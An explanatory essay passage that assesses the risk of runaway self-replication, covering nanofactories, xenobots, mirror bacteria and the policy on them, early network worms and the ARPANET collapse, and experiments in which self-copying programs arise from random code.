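If the machine were instead full of water, it would need enzymes to get energy from its food, but the chemicals required to build diamond at ordinary temperatures are reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. Enzymes also have to be flexible, and at room temperature flexible molecules shake too much for a rigid arm to place anything accurately with them. The machine would need ribosomes to make the enzymes, at which point it would be a living cell and its arms would be redundant. It's also unclear how a machine sealed in a diamond shell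 could divide, because carbon atoms can't easily be removed from diamond at low temperature.

In the discussion, Thomas Kwa objected that a machine able to place atoms precisely wouldn't need selective catalysts. bhauth later explained that enzymes do more than hold molecules in position, since many reactions also need a catalyst to lower the energy barrier. Kwa then asked what was wrong with the tips in the diamond simulations, which look nothing like enzymes. bhauth pointed to the post's section on diamond, according to which such tips would need a high vacuum. Another commenter complained that the post rules out each feature by assuming the rest of the design stays the same. For instance, electricity can carry power through the wall of a vacuum chamber, so the machine needn't take in energy-rich molecules. The commenter also suggested combining living cells, which multiply quickly, with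 dry machinery for products that cells can't make.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, which is mainly about what a hostile AI could build, replies more generally that there are too many possible designs to rule them all out, and that evolution has explored only some of them. This answers a claim of impossibility well, but it doesn't bring a working design any closer. The essay adds that ordinary-sized robot factories could also copy themselves, and cites an estimate that they might double in about five weeks. One commenter thought this skipped a stage. A machine shop can make most of the parts for another, but the commenter guessed that this would take about five years, and the shop would still have to buy its electronics. In Phoenix and Drexler's terms, it would be autoproductive, like the blacksmith's tools.

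Most of bhauth's objections concern a machine that operates in open air or water and competes with bacteria. A nanofactory could sit in a vacuum chamber with an ordinary pump, run on mains electricity, and remain viable while wasting a good deal of energy. So if bhauth is right about the chemistry, dry machines are even further from being able to survive in the open than Phoenix and Drexler claimed. The Nottingham experiments cast more doubt on the factory itself, because the team never got far enough to try the reactions it depends on.

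No fabricator or nanofactory exists yet, so nobody has tested the 2004 argument on the machines it concerns. For the same reason, the absence of grey goo accidents since 2004 isn't evidence for the argument.

### Frog cells that gather copies

Phoenix and Drexler's argument assumed that the abilities needed for runaway replication are too complicated to appear unless somebody designs them. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) described a simpler kind of copying that nobody had designed.

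The researchers took cells from early embryos of the African clawed frog and let them stick together. Within five days, each clump of about 3,000 cells became a xenobot, a ball covered in tiny beating hairs that propelled it through the water. In earlier experiments, xenobots had swept loose particles into piles as they moved, so the team replaced the particles with loose frog cells. Twelve xenobots left overnight in a dish with tens of thousands of these cells pushed some of them into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new xenobots over the next five days. When the researchers left out the original xenobots, no new ones formed.

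The copying soon stopped. Four of the five trials produced one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the one before, until the new clusters were too small to develop into swimmers. The swimmers weren't short of material, because the researchers moved each generation to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Tripling the density of the cells barely increased the size of the offspring.

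The team then used a computer to look for a better shape. The program began with 16 random shapes, simulated a swarm of each, and repeatedly copied and altered the most successful. A swarm's score was

f = g + s/p

where g is the number of generations it produced, s is the size of its largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile needs to become a new swimmer. The second term gave partial credit to swarms that couldn't yet copy themselves. One successful line began with a ball whose piles reached only 74 per cent of the required size. Without partial credit, the program would have had no reason to prefer it to a shape that gathered nothing.

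The best shape the team could also make from real cells was a C, which caught loose cells in its opening. In three trials, C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, although a fungal infection cut the first trial short. Their offspring were larger than those of ball-shaped parents, but were still balls. Because the improvement was not inherited, natural selection in the dish could not have built on it.

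Kriegman and colleagues point out that nothing in these clusters corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and blueprint. Copying in this loose sense clearly doesn't have to be built in. But the experimenters supplied living cells, each with a frog's full set of genes, that would stick to their neighbours and grow hairs without help. The parents only had to push the cells together. They couldn't feed, and they fell apart after 10 to 14 days, when the energy stored in the egg ran out. An escaped xenobot would find no loose embryo cells in a pond, so its reproduction number there would be zero. The experiments don't show that the ability to forage can also arise without being built in.

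The computer search is closer to the breeding by genetic algorithm that worried Freitas in 2000. In another simulation, the program found shapes that could copy themselves in a cluttered dish where ordinary balls failed. This is a small step towards coping with unprepared surroundings, but the researchers deliberately rewarded replication, and selection took place entirely inside a computer.

### Mirror bacteria

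Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody would have to work out how to make it replicate, because bacteria already replicate.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA thousands of units long. Once somebody can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, the same method should work with mirror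 parts. Researchers might also engineer an ordinary bacterium to produce mirror molecules and convert it into a mirror bacterium in stages.

Evolution could not produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and can't turn molecules as complex as DNA and proteins into their mirror images. This agrees with Phoenix and Drexler's view that a dangerous replicator has to be built, though a mirror bacterium could still escape by accident once someone had built it.

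Such a bacterium would find less to eat than its natural counterpart, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of them to support the bacterium. Genetic engineers could also enable it to digest ordinary glucose.

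In return, mirror bacteria would have fewer enemies. The viruses that attack bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators and natural antibiotics might fail to kill them. Immune systems might also miss them, because they recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, even without special means of causing disease.

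Nobody knows which of these effects would be larger, but an invented example shows how the outcome depends on it. If each division turns one cell into two, and half of all cells die before dividing, then R = 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the population is steady. If having fewer enemies raises survival to 60 per cent, R is 1.2. The population would then multiply about 80 million times in 100 generations if food lasted, which would take a little over three months at one division a day. If poor food instead lowers survival to 45 per cent, R is 0.9 and the bacteria die out.

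An obvious safeguard would be to make the bacteria dependent on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, like the artificial vitamins Freitas and Merkle proposed for machines. Adamala and colleagues warn that the bacteria could still escape this dependence through evolution or human error. Requiring several such substances would make escape less likely but not impossible. Unlike a machine that runs on broadcast instructions, a bacterium carries its whole genome and copies it with occasional errors. Any mutant that didn't need the substance would have a great advantage outside the laboratory. Other people could also remove the safeguards on purpose, which would be comparatively easy once the first strain existed.

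Engineers would have to add each of the abilities that grey goo needs to a nanofactory, whereas a bacterium already has nearly all of them and engineers would have to remove some to make it safe. Phoenix and Drexler's case is therefore much weaker for organisms, though their point about incentives still applies. Adamala and colleagues see little to gain from mirror bacteria because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible long-lasting drugs, without them.

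The main scientific objection is that reversed molecules might also make mirror bacteria bad at infecting anything. British scientific advisers raised this possibility, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. Adamala and colleagues would reply that a microbe the immune system barely notices may not need specialised ways of infecting its host. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from mirror proteins, and a whole living cell might provoke a stronger immune reaction. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis uncertain and say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species.

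In a later comment on the 2023 post, bhauth was not very worried either, arguing that mirror life would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary life and might just be harder for immune systems to deal with. But an invasive species can spread without being more efficient than its competitors if fewer things kill it. bhauth also saw no real benefit in making mirror life and suggested that people "maybe just don't", which is close to the policy in the warning.

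### Policy in late 2026

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent the production of a few key components, such as a full mirror genome, while allowing most work on mirror molecules to continue. Their proposal resembles the relinquishment Joy called for in 2000, but it concerns a specific organism, and people who had wanted to build that organism support it.

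The United States has since adopted part of the idea. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for Biosafety Now, reports that a federal policy published on 28 July 2026 prohibits seven categories of high-risk research, with a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms. He expected some definitions to follow when the government finalised the text. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* interprets the same reference more cautiously, as a sign that the White House may be preparing restrictions.

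Three days after the American policy on dangerous research came out, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, for the research institute RAND, that governments had not yet set out policy responses. They may have finished writing before the policy appeared, but its footnote on mirror life is still far from a plan for dealing with it.

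RAND published a proposed American strategy on the same day. RAND's *Mirror Life* calls prevention the only reliable defence, because the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. Merkle had objected to Joy that a ban is useless unless everyone obeys it, and his objection is serious here because one successful laboratory might be enough. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND proposes working with rivals, above all China, through open research and shared risk assessments, and reducing the incentives for anyone to try. RAND also calls for monitoring and verification, but expects few reliable early warning signs.

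International action has mostly been limited to warnings and meetings. kz24.news reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences, and that specialists met at the National University of Singapore on 28 September. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, calls for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. RBC-Ukraine says that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to add a ban to the agenda of their September meeting, but doesn't report an agreement.

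Any international rule would also have to define the limits of acceptable research. Work on mirror proteins for medicine and on synthetic cells for basic science could each bring a mirror bacterium closer without anyone intending to make one. RAND's project description, *Mirror life research trajectories*, notes that no established mechanism exists for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

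## Accidental copying in computer networks, 1980–1988

Computers allow a partial test of Phoenix and Drexler's argument because they routinely copy data. A computer sends a message by making a copy of it on another computer, and it copies a program from disk into memory to run it. A message or program in a network can therefore multiply without a metabolism or a fabricator, as long as the machines around it keep working normally.

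In accidental replication, a fault gives something the ability to copy itself, which it didn't have before. In an accidental loss of a limit, people deliberately set up copying and a rule for stopping it, and the rule fails. Phoenix and Drexler's argument is mainly about accidental replication, whereas three early network failures were all losses of a limit.

### The ARPANET collapse

The ARPANET was a research network that the US Defense Department set up in 1969. Small computers called Interface Message Processors (IMPs) passed messages along its lines. On 27 October 1980 almost every IMP lost contact with the others, and the network was unusable for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains why. Rosen worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network's control centre.

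Each IMP regularly sent out a routing update that listed its working neighbours and the delay on the line to each. All the other IMPs needed this information, so an IMP that received a new update sent copies to all its neighbours, including the one that had sent it. An update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. The copying then stopped, because an IMP passed on an update only if it was newer than the last one it had accepted from the same source.

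To show their order, updates carried numbers from 0 to 63, and after 63 the numbers started again at 0. A higher number was therefore not always newer, since update 2 might have come just after update 62. The IMPs counted update n as newer than update m if either

- n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or
- n < m and m − n > 32.

This works as long as updates more than half a cycle apart never circulate at the same time. An IMP could send at most 12 updates a minute, so it needed at least 2 minutes and 40 seconds to get 32 numbers ahead, and the old update should have left the network well before then.

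During the collapse, the engineers found the IMPs' memory full of updates from a single machine, IMP 50. The updates had only three numbers, which repeated in the order 8, 40, 44. By the rule,

- 40 is newer than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32, which is not more than 32
- 44 is newer than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4
- 8 is newer than 44, because 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32.

An IMP that had accepted 8 would therefore accept 40 and pass on copies, then do the same with 44, then 8 again. None of the three was ever the newest, so the copying never ended. The IMPs spent so much time and memory on these updates that they could no longer exchange the short messages that confirmed their lines were working, so they marked the lines as dead.

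Apart from their numbers, the three updates were identical, which suggested to Rosen that they were all versions of one update. In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000. Changing a single 1 to a 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. IMP 50 had been malfunctioning just before the collapse, and its neighbour, IMP 29, was losing bits in this way. Each update carried a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that reveals damage in transit. But an IMP that had to resend an update rebuilt it from its own tables, which didn't have the same protection. Rosen thought one of the two machines had probably resent update 44 at least twice, with a different wrong number each time.

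Restarting a single IMP did no good, because its neighbours sent it the bad updates as soon as it reconnected. Within an hour the engineers had worked out that they could fix the problem by instructing all the other IMPs to ignore updates from IMP 50, which was off the network anyway. Such an instruction normally reached every IMP in minutes, but this time it took three or four hours, because the engineers could control most of the IMPs only through the network that had failed.

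The designers had built in the copying and the spreading. An update was only data, which the IMPs copied. The stopping rule was built in too, and the IMPs followed it correctly, but two lost bits had produced a set of numbers that it couldn't put in order. The separate limit of 12 updates a minute didn't help, because it applied to new updates and not to copies of old ones. IMP 50 wasn't sending any updates during the collapse.

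Rosen's immediate fix was to change "≤ 32" to "< 32" in the first condition. Update 40 then no longer counts as newer than update 8, which breaks the loop. He warned that he couldn't rule out related problems, and one is easy to find. If one copy of update 44 loses the 1 that stands for 8, and another loses the 1s that stand for 32 and 4, the numbers in circulation are 44, 36 and 8, which form a loop under the new rule too. Rosen wanted a more general safeguard, an alarm that would take an IMP out of service whenever any high-priority process was using too much of the IMP's capacity, whatever the cause.

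### The Xerox worm

Before the ARPANET collapse, Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California, had written programs designed to spread from machine to machine. They first reported on them in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (May 1980) and gave a full account in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982).

The centre had more than 100 networked Alto computers. Many were idle at night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them together for large computations. A worm was a program that ran on several of these machines at once, with one part, or segment, on each. Each segment stored the worm's intended size, and the segments regularly reported to one another. If one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and sent it a copy of the program. Anyone who wanted a machine back restarted it, and the worm moved to another.

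The worm was therefore meant to copy itself, but only to replace lost segments. Shoch and Hupp had also taken some precautions. An Alto had to accept a request before loading a worm, and the worms had no software for writing to disk, so they couldn't damage anyone's files. The name came from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a "tapeworm" program spreads through a network and nobody can kill it.

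One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test its control mechanism. The next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. Some of the Altos were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which machines still had working segments of the worm.

They never established the cause, but they suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked. The surviving segments would send the program to an idle machine, the machine would crash, and the worm, still short of a segment, would try the next one. If so, the worm did so much harm because its copies didn't work. It was designed to stop copying when it had enough segments, but a segment that crashed at once never counted towards the total. The reproduction number,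 which counts only working copies, would have been close to zero while the damage spread through the building.

Shoch and Hupp had prepared an emergency stop, though they describe their worry at the time as vague. They used a separate program to send a packet that ordered every worm to stop. All the worms stopped, and people had to restart 100 dead machines by hand. The emergency stop worked because it didn't depend on the worm's own count of its segments, which had failed.

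Worms also grew when their code was undamaged. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, registers it as dead and starts a replacement. When somebody reconnects the cable, there are two worms of two segments each instead of one. Both segments followed the rule correctly, but each had the wrong count of existing copies. A link that carried messages in only one direction could have a similar effect, because one segment would register the worm as complete while another tried to start a replacement.

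The researchers responded by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept having trouble receiving messages from the others would shut down, on the assumption that it was itself at fault. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a certain size. After the test period, the worms ran without a fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. This is good evidence that people can keep self-copying programs within limits, at least where one laboratory runs both the programs and all the machines.

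Shoch and Hupp also describe Creeper, an earlier program that Bob Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote in the early 1970s. It moved from one ARPANET computer to another, and Ray Tomlinson produced a version that sometimes copied itself as well. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and shutting them down.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program on the evening of 2 November 1988. It spread across the Internet, which then mainly served universities, government laboratories and other research sites. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer network security. A Cornell commission could only speculate about his reasons because he refused to speak to it,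 *The Harvard Crimson* reported in "Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus".

Unlike Shoch and Hupp, Morris had no permission to use most of the machines his program would reach, and he wanted it to reach as many as possible without anyone noticing. Too many copies would slow a machine down and reveal the program, so he had the program check whether a machine already had a copy. If it did, the new copy was not supposed to stay. But he worried that other programmers would make their machines answer "yes" falsely to keep the program out, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. He also designed each copy to stop running when its machine was shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

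The Second Circuit found that Morris had underestimated how often the program would check each machine. Once every machine within reach has a copy, each copy makes one more, on average, for every seven checks it carries out. The reproduction number therefore stays below 1 only if a copy carries out fewer than seven checks in its lifetime. One check a day for ten days gives 10/7, or about 1.4. A program meant to spread quickly through a national network was bound to check far more often than that, so copies accumulated until machines became extremely slow or crashed.

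The one-in-seven exception may not have been the only cause of the overload. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that the check often failed to remove surplus copies, especially on busy machines. Surplus copies made machines busier, so the check tended to fail more often as copies accumulated. The program would probably have overloaded many machines even if Morris had chosen a much more cautious ratio.

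Nobody knows how many computers the program reached. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, found no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly came from an MIT estimate that 10 per cent of the university's own machines were infected. That share was applied to the roughly 60,000 computers on the Internet, but other sites didn't necessarily have the same proportion of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. He estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The losses were mostly in working time, since the program didn't destroy any files.

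Morris soon realised that his program was copying itself much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the Internet, which also cut them off from advice about repairs. As on the ARPANET eight years earlier, the runaway copying had blocked the easiest way to stop it. According to the GAO report, most sites were free of the program by the evening of Friday 4 November, two days after its release, largely thanks to computer experts at universities.

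Morris had built in the copying, the spreading and a limit on the number of copies per machine, and only the limit failed. Calling the whole episode an accident is therefore misleading. A jury convicted him, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to cause harm, but the court held that they only had to prove that he had deliberately accessed computers without authorisation.

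### Why the limits were weak

A nanofactory would need extra abilities for runaway replication, whereas copying was already useful in these networks and limiting it took extra effort. Bolt Beranek and Newman could have had the IMPs check their tables every time they used them, but this would have taken a lot of processing time or memory, and Rosen and his colleagues didn't think it worthwhile for a fault that might occur once a year. The IMPs also had hardware for detecting single lost bits, but the engineers had turned it off because it gave too many false alarms, and each alarm halted a machine until someone restarted it. Morris weakened his own limit because a strict one would have made it easy for other people to keep his program out.

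A replicator can also lose a limit much more easily than it can gain a new ability. On the ARPANET, the limit was a comparison between two small numbers, and two lost bits were enough to defeat it. Morris's limit was undamaged but failed because he had guessed one quantity badly. The asteroid miner's copy counter could fail just as easily.

These cases can't show how often limits fail, since we know of them because something went wrong. The ARPANET's updating scheme had run for a year and a half before the collapse. At the minimum rate of one update a minute, an IMP in continuous service would have sent nearly 800,000 updates in that time, and no earlier update had caused this problem.

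All three cases are consistent with Phoenix and Drexler's central claim, because no program began to copy itself unprompted or gained the ability to copy itself in new surroundings. The ARPANET updates could multiply only on IMPs, the Xerox worm only on Altos that accepted it, and Morris's program only on certain kinds of computer with known weaknesses. People also controlled the machines that did the copying and could patch, restart or unplug them, which nobody could do to replicators spread through a forest.

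## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

In the network failures of the 1980s, people had built in the copying before anything went wrong. More recently, researchers at Google have run experiments in which self-copying programs appear even though nobody writes one or rewards copying. These results are directly relevant to Phoenix and Drexler's premise that the abilities behind runaway replication are too complicated to appear unless somebody designs them.

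### A soup of random strings

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and his colleagues described the first of these experiments in *Computational Life* (2024). The experiment starts with a "soup" of strings, each made of 64 random bytes. The computer picks two strings at random, joins them end to end and runs the resulting 128 bytes as a single program, which can change its own bytes. It then cuts the result in half, returns both halves to the soup and picks another pair. A string that copies itself gets no reward, because the computer chooses pairs without regard to what the strings do.

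The strings are programs in BFF, a variant of the deliberately minimal programming language Brainfuck. In the version Agüera y Arcas describes in Nautilus magazine, only seven of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. A random string therefore has fewer than two instructions on average, and most pairings change nothing. One of the seven instructions copies a byte from one place to another, and two more mark the ends of a loop. A replicator needs a loop that copies a byte, moves to the next one and repeats until the string has overwritten its partner.

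After a few million pairings, such loops fill the soup. In one run that Nautilus illustrates, imperfect copiers were overwriting one another by about 2 million pairings, and a string that copied all 64 of its bytes emerged at about 5.6 million. The number of operations per pairing rose from a couple to thousands. Replicators arose even when the researchers switched off random mutation, because the strings alter themselves and one another as they run. The team got similar results in several other languages, but *Computational Life* also describes a very simple language in which replicators are possible but none had appeared.

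To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the whole soup, much as a computer compresses a file. Random bytes hardly compress at all, whereas thousands of copies of one string compress to almost nothing. Their measure, high-order entropy, is

(variety of the bytes, in bits per byte) − (compressed size, in bits per byte)

In a random soup, this measure is about 8 − 8 = 0. If copies of a single string with 64 different bytes fill the soup, it is about 6 − 0 = 6. A soup of only zeros scores 0 − 0 = 0, so the measure distinguishes it from a soup full of replicators. But a single replicator among thousands of random strings would hardly change the score, so the 2024 experiments could show when replicators took over but not when the first one appeared.

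### How soon the first replicator appears

An overlapping team returned to the question in July 2026. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual strings with a new detector. The detector puts a string in front of 64 bytes of random noise and runs the two together. It then puts whatever is in the second half in front of fresh noise and runs them again, for a total of five runs in a row. It runs the whole series nine times with different noise.

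The detector then compares the nine results. It counts the byte positions in the first half that match the original string in at least three results, and the positions in the second half where at least three results agree with one another. The lower count is the string's score. A string that scores at least 48 out of 64 counts as a replicator. The team didn't require a perfect 64 because many replicators contain bytes that do nothing. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the results barely change for any value above about 20. One string scores 56 even though each of its copies is shifted by two places, which eventually destroys the copying code.

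With the detector, the team could compare the original soup with a much simpler procedure, in which the computer makes random strings and tests each one without letting them interact.

| Source of the strings | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Original soup, with pairing | 5 million |
| New strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New strings, with the mix of bytes that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
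| New strings, with about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last row needs about 53 times fewer strings than the original soup. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of about 25, apparently because they compare it with the soup's 2.5 million pairings instead of the 5 million strings those pairings produced. The value 64 helps because, in the right place, it sets the reading and writing positions one string apart, so the program starts out ready to copy its own first byte onto its partner's first byte.

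Knierim and colleagues conclude that pairing programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. This is true if someone can choose the mix of bytes, but the people who chose the best mixes already knew what a replicator needs. The comparison also favours brand-new strings, because pairing changes only one or two bytes in a hundred. When the researchers randomly changed one byte in a hundred at each step, they needed 440 million tests with all byte values equally likely, and 19 million with the soup's own mix. Pairing programs in the soup took 5 million. Only the hand-picked mixes needed fewer, with the best taking about a million.

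In this language, about one random string in 29 million is a replicator before any selection has taken place. That frequency matters more than any of these comparisons for judging whether replication can arise by accident.

### Appearing without spreading

A replicator can appear without taking over. In the random procedure it never spreads, because each string stays on its own and has nothing to overwrite. Even in the original soup, some replicators appear and die out.

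Suppose, for example, that a replicator makes a working copy in 20 per cent of its pairings. If another 10 per cent of pairings destroy it, it makes two copies on average before it is lost, so its reproduction number R is 2. If its neighbours overwrite it more often, so that 25 per cent of pairings destroy it, R falls to 0.8 and its line will die out, even though its own code is unchanged.

Knierim and colleagues interfered with the soup to separate the appearance of replicators from their takeover. They tracked how copied pieces combined into longer ones and cancelled any pairing that took this beyond a set limit, returning both strings unchanged. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under tight limits, but they no longer took over. In the strictest version, the researchers cancelled every pairing that copied anything. Even so, after 50 million rounds, 40 per cent of runs had produced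 a string that the detector recognised as a replicator, although it could leave no copies in that soup.

Counting outbreaks is therefore a poor way to find out how often replicators arise. People can also prevent a runaway without preventing every replicator from appearing, provided they control how programs interact. That is easy in an experiment when one team runs the whole soup.

Once replicators spread, they keep changing. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) ran 32-byte programs on a software simulation of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They divided 524,288 random programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated it correctly was more likely to be chosen to interact with a neighbour, but the system never copied a program as a reward, so a program had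 to copy itself to leave descendants.

The first successful replicators consisted of pairs of instructions, each pair copying two bytes. They filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. They were later replaced by programs built around the Z80's block-copy instruction, which needed only a few bytes to copy themselves and could use the rest for the polynomial. Because mutations were less likely to break these programs, they took over even when the researchers removed the advantage for solving problems, though more slowly.

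Some programs evolved to behave differently when the system was testing them. In runs where long calculations reduced a program's chance of interacting, a minority stopped early during the test but not during an interaction. They relied on a memory slot that held the test question, usually a nonzero number, during the test and always held zero during an interaction. Nobody had intended the slot as a signal, so selection produced an unplanned ability without any program having a goal. But this happened after replication had begun, so it doesn't help to explain how replication starts.

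### What the host supplies

The main objection is that these programs are less self-sufficient than the word "replicator" suggests. BFF has an instruction for copying a byte. The computer reads and carries out the instructions, provides space for the copy and brings in a new partner. In the dialect that Knierim and colleagues mainly used, the reading position also moves forward automatically after each copy, although they report very similar results in other dialects.

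Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) put the objection in von Neumann's terms in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. His machine carried its own constructor, but they write that in a soup of programs the constructor is "largely externalized" to the host. A string copies only its description, and the host makes any copied description work, much as a cell does for a virus.

Nobody programmed replication into the Z80 experiment, but the host's starting settings unintentionally made it much easier. The early replicators copied themselves with PUSH, an instruction that writes to a part of memory called the stack. When two programs interacted, the simulated processor always started with the stack at the end of their shared memory, in the partner's half. A program that pushed its own bytes therefore wrote them over its partner without having to find it.

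When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction and two close relatives, a different kind of replicator evolved that used a loop to copy one byte at a time. It took over much more slowly, and when programs got no advantage for solving problems, it still hadn't fully taken over after ten million rounds. So removing the most convenient way to copy isn't a reliable safeguard if other ways remain. PUSH and the single-byte copy instruction were still available, so nobody tested a Z80 with every means of copying removed.

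One can reply that every replicator depends on things it didn't make, as a bacterium depends on the laws of chemistry. Cotler and colleagues would answer that it matters how much of the copying the laws do. In von Neumann's world of grid squares, the rules are simple and general, and the pattern itself has to contain the machinery for building another. A rule that copies a byte is much closer to complete self-copying. Programs in the soup still have to do more of the copying themselves than the numbers in Barricelli's worlds of the 1950s, which the rules copied automatically. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, see a close parallel between the two, since in both cases complex self-copying structures arose from simple local rules without a designer.

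Agüera y Arcas draws a much broader conclusion from his simulations in Nautilus. He thinks they suggest that life arises "whenever conditions permit", and that the conditions are a physical environment capable of computation, a source of noise and enough time. He acknowledges that he has no mathematical proof.

Cotler and colleagues prove that an artificial world can support any computation without supporting self-replication. In their example, small units called heads move along a row of cells, reading and writing symbols. A single head can carry out any computation, given enough time and space. But each head marks the cells it visits, and any head that meets another head or enters its marked territory stops for good. The heads therefore can't pass information to one another, and no active pattern can keep producing copies of itself. A head could still write out a full description of itself,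 as some ordinary programs do, but it couldn't make another head to read it.

This example reveals a condition missing from Agüera y Arcas's list: one thing must be able to change another into a working copy of itself. The soup easily meets this condition because it joins every pair of strings and lets either half overwrite the other. The example isn't a strict counterexample to Agüera y Arcas, because its world has no noise. That world is also contrived, since it was built to prevent replication.

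A BFF string needs about as much outside help as the blacksmith's tools that Phoenix and Drexler called autoproductive. But the smith decides each time whether to make another hammer, while every string in the soup gets help automatically. Because that help is part of its surroundings, the string is a replicator there. Anywhere else it is 64 bytes of inert data with an R of zero, so it is very far from free-range. An unchanged autoproductive factory could become a replicator in the same way if machines took over the help that people give it.

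### How rare replicators are

Avida, a system that researchers have used since the 1990s to study evolution, usually starts with a hand-written self-copying program. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) traces this choice to the designers' belief that such programs were too rare to find at random.

Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, measured how often random programs in Avida's language can copy themselves. The language has 26 instructions, and one standard handwritten replicator is 15 instructions long. If it were the only replicator of that length, a random program would match it about once in 1.7 × 10²¹ attempts. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need some 50,000 years to find it. Adami and LaBar found 58 replicators in a billion random programs, about 100 trillion times more than the handwritten example suggested.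 They counted only programs whose offspring could also copy themselves, because many others divided into two useless halves.

The estimate was so far out because there are many ways to write a replicator, and most of the instructions in each don't matter. Adami and LaBar express this as

I = −log_D(P)

where P is the fraction of random programs that replicate, D is the number of possible symbols and I is roughly how many symbols have to be right. For the 15-instruction programs I is about 5.1. Applying the same formula to the BFF soup, with 256 byte values and one replicator in 29 million strings, gives about 3.1. In other words, a replicator in that soup is about as hard to find as a string with three particular bytes in three particular places. The other 61 or so can be almost anything.

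How rare self-copying programs are depends partly on the programming language. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all of the almost 209 billion possible eight-instruction Avida programs and found 914 replicators. No seven-instruction program replicated. All 914 contained the three instructions that copy an instruction, set aside memory for an offspring and split the offspring off. Adami and LaBar point out that replicators would be very easy to find if a single symbol meant "replicate the whole program". A language without any of these instructions might have no replicators.

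How often replicators appear also depends on the mix of symbols in the random code. When Adami and LaBar generated programs with the mix of instructions typical of the replicators they had found, a billion attempts produced 14,495 replicators instead of 58, or 250 times as many. In BFF, the best mix made replicators about 300 times as common as they were when every symbol was equally likely. In both cases people chose the mix with replicators in mind. Other mixes could lower the frequency, and one with no splitting instruction would produce no Avida replicators.

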